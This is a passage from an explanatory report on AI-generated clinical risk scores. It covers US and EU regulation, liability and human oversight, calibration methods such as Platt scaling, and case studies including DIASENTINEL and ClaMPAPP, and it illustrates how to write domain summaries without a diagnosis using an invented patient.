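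Software that meets all four criteria is exempt because Congress excluded it from the definition of a device. The government can bring it back under that definition only by giving notice, allowing a period for comment, and issuing a formal order that finds the software reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Software under enforcement discretion is still a device, but the FDA has chosen not to enforce the requirements. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the agency can withdraw this discretion if it sees a need. The FDA changed the policy in January without first asking for public comment, so a hospital should find out which status a vendor claims and what the contract provides if that status changes.

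Neither status means that the FDA has checked the score. A poorly calibrated model can be exempt, and Gonzalez and Newberger warn that risk scores may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. For software outside active regulation, validation falls to the vendor and the hospital.

### Reviewing the basis for a score

The FDA recommends that developers meet the review criterion by describing the intended users and patients, the inputs, how they built and validated the algorithm, and anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data. Along with the 22% score, Mrs K.'s doctor would need to see which facts in the record it was based on and that no cognitive test was among them. She would also need to know whether the developers had tested the model on patients like Mrs K.

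In one FDA example, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, its users are qualified, and the decisions it supports are not urgent. The FDA still considers it a medical device because the doctor cannot tell which inputs it considered, whether the developers kept their test data separate from their training data, or which variables most influenced the result.

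A logistic regression with published weights can meet these demands fairly easily. An LLM that produces a probability directly is harder to review. It can write a fluent explanation afterwards, but the doctor has no guarantee that it describes how the model reached the number.

The review criterion is also limited to what the software is intended to make possible, so a product can meet it even if busy doctors never open the explanation.

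The rules for LLM systems may change. According to Covington, the January guidance doesn't address AI specifically. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the paper as neither draft guidance nor policy. In it, the FDA suggests judging these devices by their autonomy and the harm that wrong outputs could cause. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a health risk score would be at the purely informational end of the range, with prescribing at the other. This is much closer than the 2022 guidance was to how developers of score-only systems see their products.

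Hospitals that build their own models may eventually get separate rules. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has proposed that Congress create a framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argues that the law should regulate these models, but not as commercial devices.

### A credit score that counted as a decision

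Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people, including patients, the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A developer might expect a risk score to fall outside this article whenever a person makes the final decision.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected a version of that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that people will meet their payment commitments and passes it to lenders. Although the lender decides whether to grant a loan, the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

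That conclusion rested on how the bank behaved. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, stresses that the score counted as a decision because of this finding. CIPL (2024), a data policy think tank, says the score played a "determining role".

The court also warned, in a passage that the law firm Alston & Bird quotes, that companies could get round Article 22 if the score were only a "preparatory act" and the bank's refusal the only decision. People affected by automated decisions have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. If only the bank's refusal counted, they might have no right to get that information from SCHUFA, the company that knew how the score worked.

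Lawyers and regulators disagree about how far this reasoning extends into medicine. Hamburg's data protection authority, HmbBfDI (2023), considers the ruling transferable to many AI systems. It notes that banks rely heavily on SCHUFA's assessment without being able to check it, and a doctor using a vendor's proprietary score could be in the same position. DataGuidance reports the authority's view that the person who makes the final decision needs expertise. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* includes healthcare scoring among the services the ruling could affect, but treats its reach as limited where the user also relies heavily on other factors.

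If the invented clinics were in Germany and refused a specialist appointment to everyone below a cut-off, without anyone looking at the record, the score would determine the outcome in almost every case, much as it did at the bank. If Mrs K.'s doctor instead used the 22% as a reason to talk to her, examine her and order a memory test, the comparison with SCHUFA would be weak. It is also debatable whether not being invited to a memory test affects someone as seriously as being refused a loan. The SCHUFA judgment is about credit and doesn't settle how strongly a doctor must draw on a score for Article 22 to apply.

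Where Article 22 applies, health data make compliance harder. The GDPR allows solely automated decisions based on these data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Both cases also require suitable safeguards. A hospital that wants to avoid these conditions therefore needs evidence that its clinicians regularly depart from the score for their own reasons.

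### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Giving a score instead of a diagnosis does little to exempt software from the EU's medical device rules. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions generally belongs to class IIa or higher, which requires an assessment by an independent body. AI in devices that need such an assessment also counts as high-risk under the AI Act.

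Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. The article also mentions automation bias. Article 26 separately requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

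Europe's requirement that regulated software support human oversight resembles the FDA's review criterion, but developers who meet it must still meet the other requirements. In the United States, by contrast, a clinician's ability to review a recommendation helps to exempt software from device regulation.

The oversight duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed changes to the device rules that would affect how software is classified and how the AI Act applies to devices. Developers planning for 2028 can therefore expect the details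 to change again.

### American rules for hospitals and clinicians

American hospitals have their own legal duties regardless of what the FDA decides about the software. In 2024 the federal health department adopted a rule, 45 CFR 92.210, against discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". It covers healthcare organisations that receive federal health funding. They must make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. These two duties took effect on 1 May 2025.

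The rule covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, automated or not, so it applies even to a score given without a recommendation. If the clinics' dementia model uses age, as most would, the clinics have to consider whether it treats some patients unfairly. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi vacated provisions of the wider regulation that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. The case was not about the use of age or race in models, but the regulation has been politically contested, so hospitals should check the current text before relying on any summary.

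Some states also reserve certain decisions for clinicians. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prevents health insurers from using AI alone to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional has to make that decision. Illinois passed a law in 2025 that bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy. Texas allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis, but a 2025 law requires them to review the records the AI creates and to tell patients that they use it.

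These laws specify who must make or approve the decision, but they are less useful for showing whether that person exercised any judgement. A doctor who approves 200 computer-generated refusals in a morning may satisfy a requirement for a human signature, though the SCHUFA judgment suggests that a European court would look more closely at how the decisions were made.

### Lawsuits after a wrong decision

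In an American malpractice case, the usual question is whether the clinician provided the care that a reasonably competent colleague would have given. A score alone does not settle that question. If Mrs K.'s doctor saw the 22% score, did nothing and wrote nothing down, the score would be evidence that the doctor had been warned. If the doctor ordered a risky test because of the score alone, the score would be a poor defence.

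In surveys by the American Medical Association, physicians have said that protection from liability for an AI model's errors is one of the conditions they want met before adopting such tools. Courts have decided few cases about injuries involving AI in medicine, so researchers have run experiments in which members of the public judge an invented case.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose decision about a drug dose had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either followed or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who followed the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice received no similar leniency.

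In a later experiment, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues told participants about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 73% of participants sided with the patient if an AI system had flagged the bleed, compared with 56% if the radiologist had used no AI and 50% if the AI had missed the bleed too. When the AI had flagged the bleed, fewer participants sided with the patient if they were told how often the AI raised false alarms.

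Participants in both experiments read short descriptions online, which is very different from sitting through a trial, and neither experiment tested a bare probability. The results still suggest that less directive output may not protect clinicians. A score in the record can count against a doctor who disagrees with it, even if it came without a recommendation. A known false alarm rate helps her defend her decision in court, which is another reason for hospitals to measure how a score performs among their own patients.

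Fear of a lawsuit may also lead a doctor to order tests she thinks are unnecessary, if ignoring a high score seems legally riskier than acting on it. In practice, the score would then work as a recommendation, even though the software doesn't give one.

### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who work with automated systems can end up taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. In doing so they protect the technology, as the front of a car protects its passengers by crumpling in a crash. After the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, two of her cases, public attention centred on the human operators. Zhu and colleagues describe the same worry in healthcare, using the term "liability sink".

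In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. He argues that requiring a person to decide can then make matters worse, because it falsely reassures people about a flawed tool and shifts responsibility away from the agency that bought it and the company that built it.

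A score-only system can leave a doctor responsible for a decision she didn't make. Suppose the clinics set their cut-off at 30%, and Mrs K., whose score is 22%, never appears on her doctor's list. The doctor remains responsible for Mrs K.'s care, but she didn't choose the threshold and may not know that it exists. She can't correct the decision to leave Mrs K. off the list because nobody has shown it to her.

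One reply is that doctors often have more control than the operators in Elish's examples. Mrs K.'s doctor has weeks to talk to the family, repeat a test or ask a colleague, while the crew of Flight 447 had minutes. This is a good reply for slow decisions about patients the doctor sees. It is much weaker for a nurse facing a sepsis alarm, and it doesn't help with patients the software has screened out.

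Another reply is that the law can divide responsibility among several parties. Patients can sue a hospital for its own negligence, and contracts can require vendors to cover certain losses. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product, so an injured patient can claim against the manufacturer of a defective system without proving negligence. But the patient would still have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm. That may be difficult if the score was only one of several things the doctor considered, so a vendor whose software gives only a score could find it easier to blame the doctor.

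Green proposes keeping the human but requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that people can oversee it in practice, before adopting it. A hospital could apply the same test to a risk score by checking in a trial whether its own clinicians notice the score's errors.

A written agreement could divide responsibility according to who controls what. For Mrs K.'s clinics, the vendor would be responsible for its claims about accuracy and calibration, the managers who approved the cut-off for the patients it leaves out, and her doctor for what she did with the information she had. The agreement wouldn't bind a court or stop a patient from suing all three, but it would prevent the clinics from treating the doctor's signature as approval of a cut-off she never saw.

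## Producing a calibrated risk score

Mrs K. either has cognitive impairment or doesn't, so her case alone can't show whether her 22% risk score is calibrated. Testing calibration requires knowing the outcomes of a whole group of patients who received the score. According to *CURA* (2026), the vast majority of studies that predict risk with clinical language models focus on how well the models separate patients who have the outcome from those who don't, and pay little attention to calibration.

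### What the number measures

Developers have to decide what a score is the probability of before they compute it, because three quantities can all appear as a percentage.

| Quantity | Invented example for Mrs K. | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Current diagnosis | 22% chance that she has undetected impairment now | Examine a sample of patients with that score now |
| Future risk | 30% chance that a doctor will diagnose dementia within three years | Follow such patients for three years |
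| Model's confidence | 78% confidence in the answer "no impairment" | Count how often answers given with that confidence are right |

For a yes/no question, 78% confidence in "no" corresponds to a 22% risk, but a doctor who saw "Dementia check: 78%" could easily read it as a 78% risk of dementia. Confidence is harder to convert into risk when there are more than two possible answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt in which an LLM must choose the likeliest of three mouth conditions. A patient with a fourth condition would still get one of those three answers, possibly with high confidence.

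Future risk usually means the risk of a *recorded* diagnosis, because that is what researchers can find in old records. If about half of people with dementia are undiagnosed, as Barnes and colleagues estimate, a score calibrated against diagnosis codes may greatly underestimate the risk of the disease itself.

### A diagnosis inside a scoring prompt

The comparison prompt from the Cerebra dementia paper, described earlier, confuses two of these quantities, because its scale for future risk defines 0.6 as "very likely dementia now". *A Multidisciplinary AI Board for Multimodal Dementia Characterization and Risk Assessment* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) prints it in full. The prompt opens with an instruction to diagnose the risk of dementia "now" and also requires a true/false label for whether the patient has dementia. A developer could hide that label and show doctors only the probability,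 but that probability would still be based on a diagnosis.

A companion prompt for predicting future dementia uses one time frame and defines 0.6 as "very likely dementia in the future". Its scale doesn't match how often dementia occurs either. At three of the health systems in the study, between 2.87% and 8.53% of patients received a diagnosis during the prediction period. The scale defines 0.0 and 0.2 but nothing in between, where most patients' real risks probably lie.

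Liu and colleagues used these prompts only for the LLMs they compared with Cerebra. The comparison relied largely on AUC, which depends on the order of the scores, not their size, so a distorted scale would not necessarily have made it unfair. But a distorted scale would seriously mislead a doctor who read a score of 0.6 as a 60% risk.

In Cerebra, separate models estimate the risk from coded records, notes and scans, and an LLM then picks a final score between the lowest and highest estimates. Its instructions include the remark that the absolute value of the risk "does not matter", since 0.1 can be high and 0.3 can be low. The scores ranked patients fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80 for dementia within three years. Liu and colleagues describe the dashboard's estimates as calibrated, but a score chosen this way is usable as a probability only after someone has compared it with outcomes.

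A better scoring prompt would name one event and one period, such as a first dementia diagnosis within three years. It would leave out the true/false label and any scale that defines numbers by verdicts. The answer would still need checking, because clear instructions don't give an LLM knowledge of how common dementia is in a particular clinic.

### Three ways to get a score

The first option is to fit a conventional model to structured data, using logistic regression or XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. This ties the score directly to observed frequencies, though the score can still be miscalibrated.

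The second is to use an LLM's token probabilities. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a value ℓ for every token that could come next. If the question allows only "yes" or "no", developers can turn the two values into a risk:

risk = e^ℓ(yes) / (e^ℓ(yes) + e^ℓ(no))

This requires access to the model's internal values. The third option, asking the LLM to write a number such as "22%", works with any LLM. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated written numbers, or the reverse. So a vendor's evidence that one is well calibrated doesn't show that the other is.

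Token probabilities can fail badly when the LLM reasons before it answers. *TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) asked two LLMs whether each of 3,228 intensive care patients would die in hospital. When the models answered immediately, their confidence ranged from 50% to 100%. When they explained their reasoning first, it clustered near 100%, and for one model, gpt-oss-120b, the lowest confidence for any patient was 99.98%. About 72% of that model's explanations ended with a verdict, such as a statement that the patient was likely to die. The answer token then only repeated the verdict, so its probability no longer reflected the uncertainty left by the patient's record.

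*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) reports the same pattern outside medicine, in tests of whether a small LLM could recognise cause and effect. The measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, where zero is perfect. Across three datasets, the error of the token probabilities rose from about 0.01–0.02 when the model answered directly to 0.55–0.66 when it reasoned first. The error of the probabilities it wrote out as numbers fell from 0.36–0.55 to 0.01–0.09. These figures come from one small model and may not apply to others, but developers who add a reasoning step to a working risk score should test its calibration again.

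Another approach is to ask the same question several times and count the answers. Jang and colleagues tried this with ten answers per patient, which allows only eleven possible scores, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The calibration error for gpt-oss-120b was 0.236. Instructing the model to weigh the evidence for both survival and death reduced the error to 0.205.

TRIAGE trains a small LLM to write the evidence for each outcome separately and then give its answer without a verdict in between. The risk score comes from the token probabilities at the answer. On five intensive care datasets, the average calibration error was 0.038, and the average AUC was 0.873, about the same as the best conventional model's 0.870. Some of the gain in calibration may come from a change in the mix of patients used for training. In the first stage, half the examples in each batch were patients who had the outcome,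 which could teach a model to expect it far too often. The second stage used batches with realistic proportions, and the error fell from 0.180 to 0.038.

Without special training, LLMs did worse. GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model from 2025, wrote probabilities of death with an AUC of 0.84, a little below the conventional models. For sepsis within six hours, its AUC was only 0.72, compared with 0.90 for the best conventional model. Its calibration error for sepsis was 0.161, when only 4% of patients had the outcome. Newer LLMs may do better, but when the useful facts are already structured, it makes sense to start with a conventional model.

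### Calibration plots

To draw a calibration plot, researchers sort patients into groups by their scores. For each group, they plot the average predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the share of patients who had the outcome on the vertical axis. Perfectly calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. Scores are too high where the points fall below it and too low where they fall above it.

Expected calibration error summarises the calibration plot by averaging the distances from the diagonal, with larger groups counting for more. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not. It reflects both calibration and how well the model separates patients who have the outcome from those who don't.

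Calibration alone does not make a score useful. If the invented clinics gave all 10,000 patients a score of 5%, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, since 500 of the patients have undetected impairment, but they would not help the clinics decide whom to invite.

### Correcting a score

Suppose 200 patients receive a raw score of 0.60, and 30 of them have the outcome. The observed risk is 30/200, or 15%, so the score is four times too high. Dividing every score by four would be a poor remedy, because nobody could then have a risk above 25%. Recalibration usually works on the log-odds scale instead, which has no upper or lower limit:

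log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A score of 0.60 has log-odds of ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41, and a risk of 15% has log-odds of ln(0.15/0.85) = −1.73. The difference is −2.14. Adding −2.14 to the log-odds of every raw score corrects this group and lowers the others to match:

| Raw score | Log-odds | After adding −2.14 | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.85 | −2.99 | 5% |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | −1.73 | 15% |
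| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.06 | 51% |

Platt scaling, which John Platt described in 1999, can also change how far apart the scores are:

corrected log-odds = *a* × raw log-odds + *b*

Here *a* is the slope and *b* is the intercept. In the worked example, *a* is fixed at 1 and *b* is −2.14. A slope below 1 pulls extreme scores towards the middle, which helps when a model's high scores are too high and its low scores are too low. Developers can't estimate the slope from one group of patients, so they estimate *a* and *b* together from patients with a wide range of scores.

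Teams correcting a risk score's calibration need enough patients. If 30 of 200 patients have the outcome, the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 20%. Teams should also test the correction on patients they didn't use to fit it, or it will look better than it is.

Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps patients in the same order, so it can't improve a poor ranking. In the cause-and-effect tests, the token probabilities after reasoning had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than chance, so no recalibration could have made them useful.

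### Why a change in prevalence breaks the score again

A correction fitted in one clinic depends on how common the condition is there. By Bayes' rule, a patient's odds of having the condition are the odds for the whole group multiplied by a factor for how strongly the patient's findings point to it. If the group odds change but the findings remain as informative, every patient's odds change by the same factor.

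Suppose the 200 patients came from the invented clinics, where 5% have undetected impairment, and the clinics then lend the software to a memory clinic where 20% do. The odds of impairment rise from 0.05/0.95 to 0.20/0.80, a factor of 4.75. For patients with a raw score of 0.60, the software would still report a corrected risk of 15%, but their true risk would be about 46%. In a group where 2% are impaired, the true risk would be about 6%.

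If prevalence were the only difference, the memory clinic could correct the score by adding ln(4.75), or 1.56, to the log-odds, but other things usually differ too. Most patients in a memory clinic are there because someone noticed a problem, so a relative's report that the patient repeats questions is less useful for distinguishing patients who have the condition from those who don't. The slope may then be wrong as well as the intercept, and the clinic needs outcomes from its own patients to correct both.

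### Diabetes risk from token probabilities

*DIASENTINEL* (Shueh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built with data from one hospital, that estimates the risk of new type 2 diabetes within a year. The team trained an open LLM, Qwen2.5-14B, on structured facts from patients' records. The software converts the probabilities of two answer tokens into a raw score, then calibrates it with Platt scaling.

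The raw scores averaged 21.3%, although only 6.0% of patients developed diabetes. The fitted correction had a slope of 1.0049 and an intercept of −1.5693. Since the slope is almost exactly 1, nearly all of the error was in the overall level, as in the worked example. The corrected scores averaged 6.0%. A raw score of 50% became about 17%, so a hospital that recalibrates a model must also convert any threshold set on the old scale.

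The system then sorts patients into three tiers:

| Tier | Corrected score | Patients | Average predicted risk | Developed diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5.6% or more | 1,619 | 11.5% | 11.7% |
| Medium | 3.5% to 5.6% | 1,184 | 4.8% | 5.2% |
| Low | Below 3.5% | 2,179 | 2.4% | 2.2% |

The predictions match the outcomes closely, but the match may be closer than it would be for new patients. The table covers 4,982 patients, exactly twice the 2,491 in the separate test set, so it probably includes the patients the team used to fit the correction.

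The label "high" is also questionable, because the top tier starts at a risk of 5.6%, slightly below the average, and includes almost a third of the patients. Of the patients in that tier, 88% did not develop diabetes within the year. The cut-off may be reasonable for offering a cheap blood test, but few doctors would guess from the label that it is so low.

The LLM added little to the score itself. On the test set its AUC was 0.737, compared with 0.731 for XGBoost and 0.697 for logistic regression, and the margins of error overlapped. XGBoost did better on a measure that focuses on finding rare cases (0.211 against 0.146). The LLM's Brier score was 0.054, close to the roughly 0.056 from giving every patient a risk of 6%, so its one advantage over that guess was a modest ability to rank patients.

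When a doctor opens a patient's page, the system also produces a report. Fixed rules pick out abnormal results and trends, a search tool finds passages in American diabetes guidelines, and a second LLM writes a five-part report with recommendations. Four rule-based checks then compare the report with the risk score and tier, the test values, the trends and the cited sources. In a fifth check, an LLM assesses whether the guidelines support the recommendations.

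Shueh and colleagues tested the checks on artificial cases. The rule-based checks caught all 12 planted errors and raised no false alarms on 12 clean cases. The LLM check caught 16 of 20 unsupported claims. In three of the four misses it returned "uncertain", which the software treats as a pass. A hospital could easily change that rule so a doctor sees the uncertain cases.

The checks don't alter the report, and doctors can accept or override each result. The checks can confirm only that the report repeats the score correctly, not that the score is right for the patient. The model doesn't use age, and the team has not yet tested whether its scores are equally well calibrated for men and women. Because the report recommends actions, DIASENTINEL as a whole is directive, even though its first stage produces only a score and a tier.

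### Appendicitis scores in two German hospitals

*Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026) describes ClaMPAPP, a system for children with suspected appendicitis. An LLM reads a description of the case and fills in a fixed list of symptoms, test results and ultrasound findings. Simple rules delete impossible values, such as a body temperature of 50°C. XGBoost, rather than the LLM, then calculates the risk score, and the LLM writes a report that presents the score alongside the findings.

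ClaMPAPP uses an XGBoost model trained on 580 children in Regensburg, and was tested on 202 others there and on 301 in Düsseldorf. In Regensburg it missed 2 of 86 cases of appendicitis. Llama 3.1 8B, the LLM used in the system, missed 21 when it made the diagnosis itself, and the much larger GPT-5.5 missed 17. In Düsseldorf ClaMPAPP missed 15 of 230 cases, compared with 78 for GPT-5.5, but it wrongly flagged 43 of the 71 children without appendicitis, compared with 10 for GPT-5.5. ClaMPAPP missed fewer cases there partly because it flagged more children.

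In Regensburg, the design also made the system less sensitive to the order of the facts. When the researchers swapped the two halves of each case description, Llama's accuracy fell from 66% to 48%, while ClaMPAPP's fell only from 85% to 81%. In Düsseldorf, the swap raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 71% to 80%, and it overtook ClaMPAPP, which scored 76%.

These results warrant caution. An LLM wrote the case descriptions from tables of hospital data, so they were tidier than real notes. The extracted facts include the length of the child's hospital stay, which nobody knows when the child arrives and which may depend on whether surgeons operated. If XGBoost used it, the results would look better than they should. The full system's Düsseldorf results are also identical, down to the last patient, to those the paper lists elsewhere for a different model, LightGBM. This could be a coincidence, but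 a mix-up seems more likely.

The calibration results show that a score calibrated at one hospital can be badly miscalibrated at another. About 43% of the children tested in Regensburg had appendicitis, compared with 76% in Düsseldorf. The fitted intercept and slope were −2.936 and 1.113 in Regensburg, and −0.060 and 0.513 in Düsseldorf. With these values, the Platt formula converts a raw score of 0.60 into a risk of about 8% in Regensburg and 54% in Düsseldorf. The difference in prevalence alone would have raised the 8% only to about 27%, so other differences between the hospitals must also have contributed.

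Recalibration reduced the calibration error from 0.167 to 0.039 in Regensburg and from 0.096 to 0.026 in Düsseldorf. Bateni and Abdolali acknowledge that they fitted and tested these corrections on the same children. They advise treating the output as a relative score until a hospital has validated it locally.

### "High risk: consider surgical consultation"

Bateni and Abdolali allow the LLM that writes ClaMPAPP's report to use "non-prescriptive triage language", such as "High risk: consider surgical consultation", but not to give definitive instructions about diagnosis or treatment.

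The phrase is more than a score, because "high risk" is a tier and "consider surgical consultation" names an action. That makes it directive output, however politely worded, so by Reilly and Evans's standard it needs an impact analysis. In favour of their description, "consider" leaves the doctor free to say no, and a surgeon who examined the child might well decide against an operation.

The wording could have a large effect in practice. If the phrase appeared for every child the system flagged, it would have appeared for 43 of the 71 children in Düsseldorf who didn't have appendicitis. A doctor in a busy emergency department might find the phrase hard to ignore.

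A score-only version would give the locally calibrated probability, the findings behind it and any important missing tests. If the hospital wants every child above a certain risk to see a surgeon, it can put that rule in its own protocol. An LLM with no fixed wording might write "consider surgical consultation" for one child and "urgent surgical review" for another with the same score.

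## Writing domain summaries without a verdict

A domain summary is supposed to leave the diagnosis open, but its wording, its domain scores or its choice of facts can each lead the doctor to a diagnosis before they finish reading.

### Dividing a record into domains

The invented clinics use four domains for cognitive impairment: memory, language, daily function and mood. An extra, unscored section lists medical problems that could affect any of them, such as an infection, poor hearing or a sedating medicine. Each domain covers something a doctor could ask about separately. A domain summary can include whether a patient manages her own tablets, but not whether she has dementia, because that is the final decision.

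The clinics also need a rule for where to record each fact. Mrs K.'s missed appointments could reflect poor memory, low mood or an unreliable bus. If the software lists them under both memory and daily function, the same evidence appears to count twice. The clinics therefore record them once, under daily function, and note that the reason is unknown.

Keeping the domains separate makes mistakes easier to correct. If Mrs K.'s doctor learns that the pharmacy had run out of her tablets, the doctor can change the daily function entry without changing the memory entry. In a merged paragraph about "cognitive decline", the doctor would have to work out which conclusions depended on the late refill. Separate domains also make gaps easier to see. Mrs K.'s record contains nothing about her language, and an overall impression would hide that.

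In *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning*, Demirel, Shi and colleagues (2026) had an LLM study 40 patients' records and write instructions for summarising any patient's risk of developing high blood pressure. The instructions forbid a final yes/no label and divide the summary into eight domains, including blood pressure readings, medicines, kidney function and temporary disturbances such as acute illness. For each domain, the summarising LLM records the evidence, how recent it is and how much confidence it deserves. It also notes the source of each major item and any important missing facts, such as the lack of an outpatient reading in the past 12 months.

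The template still includes parts of a verdict. It sorts recent readings into standard categories, including "Stage 1 Hypertension", even though the task is to predict a diagnosis of hypertension. It also invites recommendations, such as referral to a kidney specialist. A designer who wants a summary without a verdict has to check every field, not just the last line.

Suppose that in June a nurse noted that Mrs K. named all her tablets and doses correctly. A complete memory entry would then have five parts:

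| Part | Mrs K.'s memory entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Repeats questions |
| Date | 12 March |
| Source passage | "Daughter says she repeats questions" (doctor's note) |
| Contrary evidence | 4 June: named all tablets and doses correctly (nurse's note) |
| Domain score | 2 out of 3 |

The source passage lets the doctor see that the finding is a relative's remark and not a test result. The experiments covered later address whether citations make doctors more careful or only more trusting. Contrary evidence needs its own line because an LLM told to look for signs of impairment may not report signs of good memory.

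The domain score needs a written scale. On the clinics' scale, 0 means a normal test or screen, 1 means only indirect signs such as a late refill, 2 means that someone who knows the patient has described a problem, and 3 means an abnormal test. A domain with no information has no score. Mrs K.'s score of 2 therefore describes the kind of evidence in her record, not how ill she is.

### One patient, two summaries

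Suppose also that Mrs K. was confused during a hospital stay for a chest infection in 2019, and that "confusion" is still on her problem list. Here are two summaries of the same record.

| Section | Factual version | Version that gives a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 12 March: daughter says she repeats questions. 4 June: named all tablets and doses correctly. No cognitive test on file. | Progressive short-term memory loss, consistent with early Alzheimer's disease. |
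| Language | No information. | No language problems. |
| Daily function | Blood-pressure tablets collected seven weeks late. Two missed appointments. Reasons not recorded. | Late refill and missed appointments suggest that she can no longer manage her affairs. |
| Mood | May: depression screen negative. | Depression excluded as a cause. |
| Medical history | 2019: confusion in hospital during a chest infection. No later episode recorded. | Known history of confusion. |

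This summary leaves a doctor little to consider except whether to agree. A simple word filter could remove "consistent with" and "suggest", but it would miss "progressive", which is invented, since one remark in March can't show that anything is getting worse. It would also miss "known history of confusion", which is true but leaves out the infection and the date. "Depression excluded" turns a negative screen, which can be wrong, into a settled fact.

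The factual version isn't completely neutral, because someone chose to put memory first and to mention the missed appointments but not, say, the flu jab she turned up for. But a doctor can check each statement against the record and reach a different conclusion from the same facts.

Some clinicians would prefer the second version because it is shorter and reads like a colleague's letter. But a colleague who writes "consistent with early Alzheimer's disease" has usually met the patient and can answer questions about that conclusion.

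### Adding up the domain scores

Mrs K. scores 2 for memory, 1 for daily function and 0 for mood. If the clinics add these scores and label everyone with a total of 3 or more "possible impairment", they have created a diagnostic rule with a threshold, even if they call the result a summary.

The total also hides information the doctor needs. If Mr L. has 0 for memory, language and daily function but 3 for mood because of an abnormal depression screen, his total is also 3. He gets the same label as Mrs K., although his record points to a different problem. The total also depends on how the clinics handle missing scores. Mrs K.'s language domain is unscored, so her total is 3 out of 12 if the clinics count it as zero and 3 out of 9 if they leave it out. Counting it as zero assumes that she has no language problem, while leaving it out assumes that her language resembles the rest of her record.

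Adding up domain scores creates a prediction rule that weights every domain equally. The clinics have no evidence that this rule predicts well, although it might. If they want an overall number, they should develop and calibrate it like any other risk score.

Leaving the total off the screen may not be enough, because readers can add small numbers in their heads. The template for high blood pressure comes close to giving a total by counting each patient's high, moderate and minor risk features. The clinics could make adding harder by replacing each digit with its meaning, such as "described by a relative" for memory and "indirect signs only" for daily function.

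### How interpretation affects a downstream model

Interpretive wording can be useful when the summary is input for another model. Demirel and colleagues tested this on EHRSHOT, a public set of records from 6,739 patients at Stanford Medicine. They used 15 yes/no prediction tasks, none of them about cognitive impairment. Three tasks were about hospital care, such as readmission within 30 days; six were about new diagnoses within a year; five were about abnormal blood tests; and one was about chest X-rays.

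For each case, an LLM wrote an interpretive summary with sections on risk factors, protective factors, unknowns and the overall weight of the evidence. It then made a stripped version by deleting the section that weighed the evidence and any phrases such as "suggests", "consistent with" or "reassuring". Separately, it wrote a list of relevant facts, under instructions not to interpret them.

In an invented case from the paper, a 72-year-old woman's blood sodium has fallen from 138 to 131 in 24 days, and she recently started a diuretic. The interpretive summary explains that this drug lowers sodium most in the first weeks, links her tiredness and nausea to low sodium, and ends with "elevated prior risk". The stripped version keeps the readings, the drug, its start date and the symptoms.

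The team converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trained a logistic regression on those numbers. They compared the results after training on 20 labelled cases and on all the available ones, about 1,260 to 2,620 per task. The table also includes a template like the one for high blood pressure, with the same factual fields for every patient.

| Text given to the classifier | AUC, 20 labelled cases | AUC, all labelled cases |
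|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | 0.701 | 0.772 |
| Same summary, interpretation removed | 0.687 | 0.770 |
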